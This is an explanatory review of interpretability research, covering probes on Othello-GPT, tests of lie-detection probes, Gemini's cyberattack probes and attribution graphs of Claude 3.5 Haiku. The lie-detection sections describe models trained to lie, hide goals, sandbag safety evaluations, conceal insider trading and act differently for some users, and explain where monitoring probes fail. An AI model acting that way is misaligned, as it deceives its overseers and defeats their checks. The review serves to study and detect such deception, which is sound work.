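A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

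Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. By that standard, its own method would have been the least selective of those it compared, but its other tests indicated the opposite. A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because position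 alone could reveal the answer.

For Othello, the obvious shortcut is to remember who placed each disc and ignore the flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that this shortcut predicts a square's state with 80 per cent accuracy. A linear probe for black and white reached only 74 per cent, so its score is not evidence that the model tracks flips. When the discs were labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead, the shortcut reached 81 per cent and a linear probe 99 per cent, which closes 92 per cent of the gap between the shortcut and a perfect score. Garg also found that some published probes for other properties, including truth on certain datasets, did little better than a classifier given only the text.

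Even a selective probe may find information that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on the remaining activations. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

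They applied the method to BERT's final layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. This figure is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
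| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase well above chance, but removing that information did not lower the model's accuracy. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Across six properties, they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much the property mattered to the model's predictions.

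The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and an earlier layer may already have used that information. It can also remove too much. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations, and accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent. Deleting random directions lowered it to 12.3 per cent, so most of the damage may have had nothing to do with grammar. The Othello edits are better evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds, because they changed the predictions to the particular moves that the rules required.

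### How the model computes the board

The edits show that the model's representation of the board affects its predictions, but not how the model computes that representation. Nanda and colleagues explained the easiest part, which is how the model identifies empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to the current position in the sequence. A probe for empty squares was 76.8 per cent accurate before these heads and 98.9 per cent accurate after them. The model also uses a direction in its activations to represent whether the latest move flipped a disc, and subtracting that direction changed the predicted moves largely as expected.

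From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This does not fit a simple account in which the model first works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked at this stage, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model may use several mechanisms at once.

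*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence of many local rules. For example, after a move at A4, one rule shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied. This shift is correct if the move captured discs along that row, but the rule also applies when B4 or C4 already belonged to the player who moved, and later layers must then correct the mistake. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

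The report found a similar collection of local rules in how the model chooses moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2 per cent of them almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons usually had a small effect. In layers 3 to 6 (counting from zero), it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 per cent. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15 per cent, so those neurons normally make legal moves less likely. The report suggests that they help even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games. It could not rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the local rules.

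Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* replied that local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. The obvious way to work out the board is to play through the moves in order, which can take up to 60 steps, but the model has only 8 layers. A layer cannot use the board it computes for one move to compute the board for the next. One commenter added that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also looks like a long series of local checks when it runs on a processor.

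Whether the rules count as an algorithm depends partly on the level of description, as with modular addition. But the model's rare illegal moves may come from positions that individual rules handle badly, and the board probe would not identify those positions.

### The dispute over world models

Othello-GPT became a standard example in the argument over whether models that predict sequences learn a world model, an internal model of the process that produced them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board layout. Their result suggests that the original finding applies to more than one network.

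Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models also rely on the board when they learn something new. They trained their own models on Othello, then fine-tuned them on small datasets that gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels when the boards differ. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. In four other architectures, training on Othello improved the first score but worsened the second.

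The models tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict the whole board, the predicted board often had some wrong squares but still implied exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that the models recover "enough of" the board to find those moves. These errors are compatible with the high probe scores. If a probe is 99.6 per cent accurate on each of 64 squares and its errors are independent, it will get at least one square wrong on about 23 per cent of boards.

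The gap was larger in physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. But after it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

The fine-tuning test doesn't overturn the editing experiments, because it measures how a model learns a new task, while the editing experiments test how a trained model chooses moves. Random labels also make the test harsh, since even a perfect representation of each square would not make it easy to learn an arbitrary label for every whole board. But Vafa and colleagues also tried simple questions, such as which colour has more discs, and models that scored better on the main test generally did better on these too. A more serious reservation is that their models' top predictions were legal only about 90 per cent of the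 time, so they may have represented the board less well than the original Othello-GPT.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT has a world model in the limited sense that it represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. It argues that this evidence does not settle whether the model could work out the rules of another game from examples.

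## Probes for lies and deception

Li and colleagues could check their Othello probes against a program that works out the true board, but nobody has such a program for lies. Researchers usually define a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, so the label depends on what a model believes as well as what it writes. This also makes probes attractive, because a lie and a sincere answer can consist of the same words, and an auditor would then have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

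### From true statements to deceptive intent

In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a direction that represents truth, without using labels. As Nyoma (2026) explains in *Rift*, their method relied on logical consistency. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a truth direction should give them opposite scores. Other features can satisfy the same rule, and Farquhar and colleagues later showed that such methods often find a prominent feature other than truth.

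In 2023, Marks and Tegmark instead trained a probe on labelled statements, such as claims about where cities are and what Spanish words mean in English. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt this probe as a logistic regression (a linear probe that outputs a probability) on the residual stream at the last token of each statement.

A truth probe should reverse its answer when someone adds "not" to a statement. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Levinstein and Herrmann raised an early objection by showing that probes published by Azaria and Mitchell misclassified even the negations of statements from their own training data. Training on negated statements as well, as von Klinski and colleagues did, addresses this problem but not other shortcuts that probes can learn.

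A truth probe doesn't quite meet an auditor's needs, because a model can state a falsehood by mistake or mislead people with true statements. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive in Llama 3.3 70B. They presented simple facts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained the probe to distinguish between the two instructions, and excluded the last five tokens so that it couldn't rely on how the statement ended.

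The probe was tested on responses in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging) or played a character with a reason to deceive. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, was above 0.96. At a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary responses, it reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of the deceptive ones.

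Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the probe classifies a response by the average score of its tokens. When they corrected this, the catch rate on the role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

### When deception is rare

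Even the higher catch rate would leave an auditor with mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose that 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and flags 1 per cent of honest ones. In a million responses, it raises

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The probe would raise about 105 false alarms for each true one. Catching every deceptive response would only improve the ratio to 100 to 1. The probe would have to flag no more than about 1 honest response in 10,500 to keep false alarms from outnumbering true ones. The same probe would be far more useful where 1 response in 10 is deceptive, because it would raise more than ten true alarms for each false one.

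A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most lies at a strict threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that had an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset but caught none of its 139 lies. The lies mostly scored higher than honest answers to similar questions, but they all fell below a threshold set on ordinary chat. When Al Zami and colleagues instead set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any of four models.

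### One probe on several kinds of lie

These lies came from Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses, all written by the models under test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that in two of the datasets, the model lies under "harm pressure". It either denies knowing the answer to a question from a user with a harmful purpose, or chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions.

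The benchmark's main probe, trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe at layer 40. The table gives each probe's AUROC.

| Dataset | What the model lies about | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | its own established self-description | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | facts about the world | 0.95 | 0.97 |
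| Insider trading | its own trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | the answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | whether it knows such an answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender secret | whether it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |

A score of 0.12 means that the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reading a later layer fixed this but stopped the probe from detecting insider trading. An auditor who didn't know what kind of lie to expect therefore couldn't choose the right layer in advance.

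Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find which choices most affect performance. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the facts. With Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions, the AUROC ranged from 0.984 on the convincing game to 0.374 on a test in which models contradict known facts under pressure.

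They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721 over ten datasets, slightly above the original probe's 0.689. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they needed the test labels to do this. On artificial data with a known kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases. Specialised probes may therefore help an auditor who has a specific threat in mind, but they are unlikely to cover unexpected threats.

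The activations may contain the relevant information even when a probe fails. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even when restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. The first probe had learned a combination of directions that worked for role-play but not elsewhere.

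Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each of the 100 directions and kept the 19 that seemed most general. This raised the weaker insider-trading score to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only to 0.662. Al Zami and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 on why probes fail to transfer. Kirch and colleagues found that probes perform worse when trained on text the model didn't write, and Kumar found that they can rely on style.

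### Obedience and wording

In most training data, truth is correlated with something else that a probe could detect. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was staged. They first compared the persona's false answers with true answers from the ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the persona's instructions appeared only before the false answers, so a probe could succeed by recognising them.

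They therefore placed both answers after the persona's instructions. The AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Another test separated telling the truth from following instructions. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probes compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.170 on such pairs and the rebuilt truth probe scored 0.070, so both mostly tracked whether the answer followed instructions.

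Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and added examples in which the model was instructed to answer wrongly. The probe scored 1.000 on the obedience test, as expected from its training. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence that it had learned something more general. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 on the personas.

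The wording of an answer can mislead researchers too. In the knowledge-report dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are claims not to know something. Checking whether a reply makes such a claim, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues removed this clue by keeping only replies that read "I do not know the answer." (78 lies and 112 honest replies). The layer-40 probe's AUROC then fell from 0.936 to 0.779. Even that score is less impressive than it looks, because some random directions reached 0.733.

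They also built a direction without any examples of lying. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denials after each, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This direction scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral on identically worded replies, above nearly all random directions, but it failed on a small sample from Gemma. The lies and honest denials were replies to different questions, so the direction could still be detecting a difference between the questions.

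### The difficulty of labelling a lie

A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The fine-tuning might instead have changed its belief or taught it to repeat the phrase automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A probe that did not flag such a model's statements as lies might therefore have been right.

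Labels can also be wrong because a dataset's official answers are unreliable. In the harm-pressure choice dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers correctly in neutral conditions and incorrectly under pressure. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's responses, it disagreed with the official answer in 34 per cent of the supposed lies, so some of them may be reasonable answers to badly marked questions.

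To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that mention a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model's hidden belief was that the user is female. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée", but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

Probes did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. They were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where guessing scores 0.5. The median fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that showed up in that reasoning.

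They acknowledge that testing lie detectors is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method already detects. Every benchmark might therefore omit the lies that would worry an auditor most.

### More training data and larger probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the labelling problem by training probes on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. Anyone can label such a statement from the transcript, whatever else the model believes. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups and trained several kinds of probe, including a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. Few of the transcripts came from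 the models they tested, so training probes on other models' text is not always a serious handicap.

They also tested the probes on lies that a transcript alone can't reveal. In one case, two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. The probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, it scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five; on the other three, it scored 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues.

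These results are much better than those Cooney and colleagues reported, but the probe may not fully explain the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

The model with the score of 0.63 secretly underperformed at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation. Their explanation is plausible, but a lie detector is hard to prove wrong when researchers can always question whether a response labelled as a lie really was one.

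One of the models recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denied doing so. With these customers, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 2 per cent of honest answers. With users of the free service, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials, so an auditor who posed as a free user would have found nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal.

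The probes were also slightly better at spotting sabotage by AI agents than language models that read the transcript, with an AUROC of 0.987 compared with 0.977 on one benchmark. But Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. If 1 response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 94 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest ones would raise about 213 false alarms for each correct one. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less reliable.

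### Probes in Gemini

Google uses probes in public versions of its Gemini models to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not deception by the model. This task is easier to define than detecting deception because experts can label such requests by reading them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind these probes. A probe reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt.

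Long prompts caused the most trouble. A basic linear probe averages its score over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it makes up about 0.01 per cent of the terms in this average. The basic probe missed 99.1 per cent of attacks in long prompts. Probes that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed almost none, but one of them flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3.0 per cent of the attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts, despite being trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts increased the cost 22-fold.

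Elsewhere, the selected probe still wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of legitimate security questions. It missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Because real attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

The lowest error came from letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8 per cent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide. A probe can be useful in this way even if it isn't reliable enough to act on alone. Cooney and colleagues similarly think lie-detection probes could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but are far from being able to show with high confidence that a model has no hidden goal.

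### What a score leaves out

A high probe score indicates that the activations resemble those of the deceptive examples the probe was trained on. It doesn't show which part of the prompt or which attention heads produced that state, or whether later layers used it. The Othello researchers tested whether later layers used the board state by editing it in the model's activations and checking whether the predicted moves changed. Studies of deception probes often skip this step, and Yoo and Skapars state that they did not test whether their directions have any causal effect.

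The few interventions so far suggest that a direction can be good for detecting lies without controlling whether the model lies. Al Zami and colleagues tested Llama in 27 role-play scenarios, each with an unfavourable fact to hide, and rated how fully it disclosed the fact from 0 to 1. Adding a direction that separates deceptive personas from honest ones lowered the average from 0.48 to 0.20. Adding the direction of their layer-40 probe lowered it by only 0.09, which could have been chance. Even the larger drop may have come from a change in speaking style, because the answers took on the manner of the deceptive personas.

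Nyoma's probe for small models perfectly separated instructed lies from honest answers across three subjects, but all the lies used the same role-play template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than the lying. Adding a deception direction to honest runs produced incoherent text rather than lies, and subtracting it from deceptive runs failed to restore the truth in all eight attempts. To find out why a model lied, an auditor would have to trace the computation that led to the answer.

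## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing how a language model chooses its next token on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, which was developed partly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced one another and the output. The pieces of these graphs have labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and are much smaller than the whole attention heads that made up the indirect-object circuit.

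### How to build and test a graph

Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, so the first step is to replace them with features that are easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders, sparse networks trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Unlike sparse autoencoders, transcoders capture how the layer turns one set of features into another.

Their transcoders are also cross-layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With x_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

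a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

and the predicted MLP output adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises active features as well as prediction errors, so only a few are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that single-layer transcoders tend to learn the same feature again at each layer where it persists. On a prompt about Copenhagen, they produced a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hid a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. If the original model also has this chain, the shorter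 graph misrepresents the model.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which often predicts a different token from the original. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local version that matches the original exactly. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the true MLP output, and they freeze the attention patterns and the denominators in the model's rescaling steps at their original values for that prompt. These changes guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

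With these values fixed, one feature's direct effect on another's input is linear. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_s→t adds up the direct routes between them through the residual stream and attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.5 and error terms contribute 0.5, the total input is 4, and one-eighth of it is unexplained.

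Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and keeps those that account for about 80 per cent of that influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500. The researchers then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and manually group features with similar roles.

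The last step is to test the graph on the original model. The researchers change the activations of a group of features, often to a negative multiple of their original values, and adjust the MLP outputs accordingly up to a chosen layer. Later MLP outputs can change in response, but the attention patterns stay frozen. Ameisen and colleagues note that a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to agree with the graph, because the test and the graph use the same weights. Indirect effects and changes in the model's answer are more informative.

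### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. One route first identifies the state and then finds its capital. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The other route is a memorised association between the two cities, in which "Dallas" features connect directly to "Austin" features.

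Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and labels before they ran the interventions, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model produce words that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

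This swap is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce "Sacramento". It does not show how much of the original preference for "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the direct connections.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The paths combine to favour 95.

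The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. The network needs an intermediate step of this kind because each feature responds to a weighted sum of its inputs. If h(a, b) is a feature's total input for the problem a + b, then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both values on the left to be positive. At least one value on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

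Interventions mostly supported the separation between the paths. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact and changed the answer to 98. The sum 9 + 9 would also end in 8, but Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

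The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku had to predict the year, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than a graph of one sum could provide.

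When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. A graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as the graph for the short prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, the description is wrong but not deceptive, and there would be no lie for a lie detector to flag.

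Addition features are unusually easy to check because the researchers could plot each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Before they did, they thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature labelled "harmful request", so labels like that are probably less accurate.

The graphs also showed Haiku planning rhymes in poetry. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features produced a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, activating features for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the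 transcoder missed them.

### How much of the computation a graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words.

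Without error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model matched its top token 50 per cent of the time. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The test is also strict, because an error in any layer can spoil the final prediction. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

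Two scores measure how much these errors affect a graph. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error terms, weighted by each node's importance. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If 80 per cent of every node's input were explained, only 64 per cent of the influence would remain traceable after two steps. In one example from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With single-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

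Error terms sometimes hide what an attribution graph is meant to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with misspellings and random capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are least likely to be accurate on unusual inputs like this one, which an auditor would want to understand.

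Pruning removes more of the explanation. In a graph for an acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the default of 55 and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in the papers leave out still more, and Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

A graph for one prompt may not apply to a similar one, even when the model gives the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Transcoders can split what looks to a person like one concept into many features, and this seemed to get worse in larger transcoders.

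The graphs also show only active features by default, although a feature's absence can be what matters. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. An auditor who didn't know which comparison to make could easily miss them.

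The researchers also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. One layer after a change, the local replacement and the original responded similarly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means a change in exactly the same direction. The differences grew substantially over later layers. The graphs are therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but less reliable for long chains of effects.

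### Why attention heads attend where they do

Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph can show what a head moved but not why it attended to that position. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model copied the name. The earlier analysis of induction heads in small models also explained the matching step that led the heads to the right token.

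Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap in July 2025. A head's attention score (before the softmax) depends on the residual stream at two positions, so they used sparse autoencoders to split both streams into features. If f_i and g_j are the feature activations at the query and key positions, and d_i and d_j are the features' directions, the score is

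Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms for constants and errors

Each term in the sum measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers look at the largest terms first.

Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which attention heads carried each connection in the graph. The number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they placed an autoencoder after every layer to make each connection cross only one attention layer. But connections through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may be more specific to the prompt.

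In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads for this effect. They suspect that other heads compensated, because they needed to change fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest.

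Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers when asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Surprisingly, there was no clear evidence that Haiku first works out the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question. Some of the same heads appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

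In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Haiku chose option B, 1945, because certain heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option changed the answer. But error terms obscured how the model had identified 1945 as correct, which is what an auditor would most want to know. The method also explains each position's score separately, while the attention pattern depends on how all the scores compare, so researchers still have to look by hand for reasons why a head ignored the other positions.

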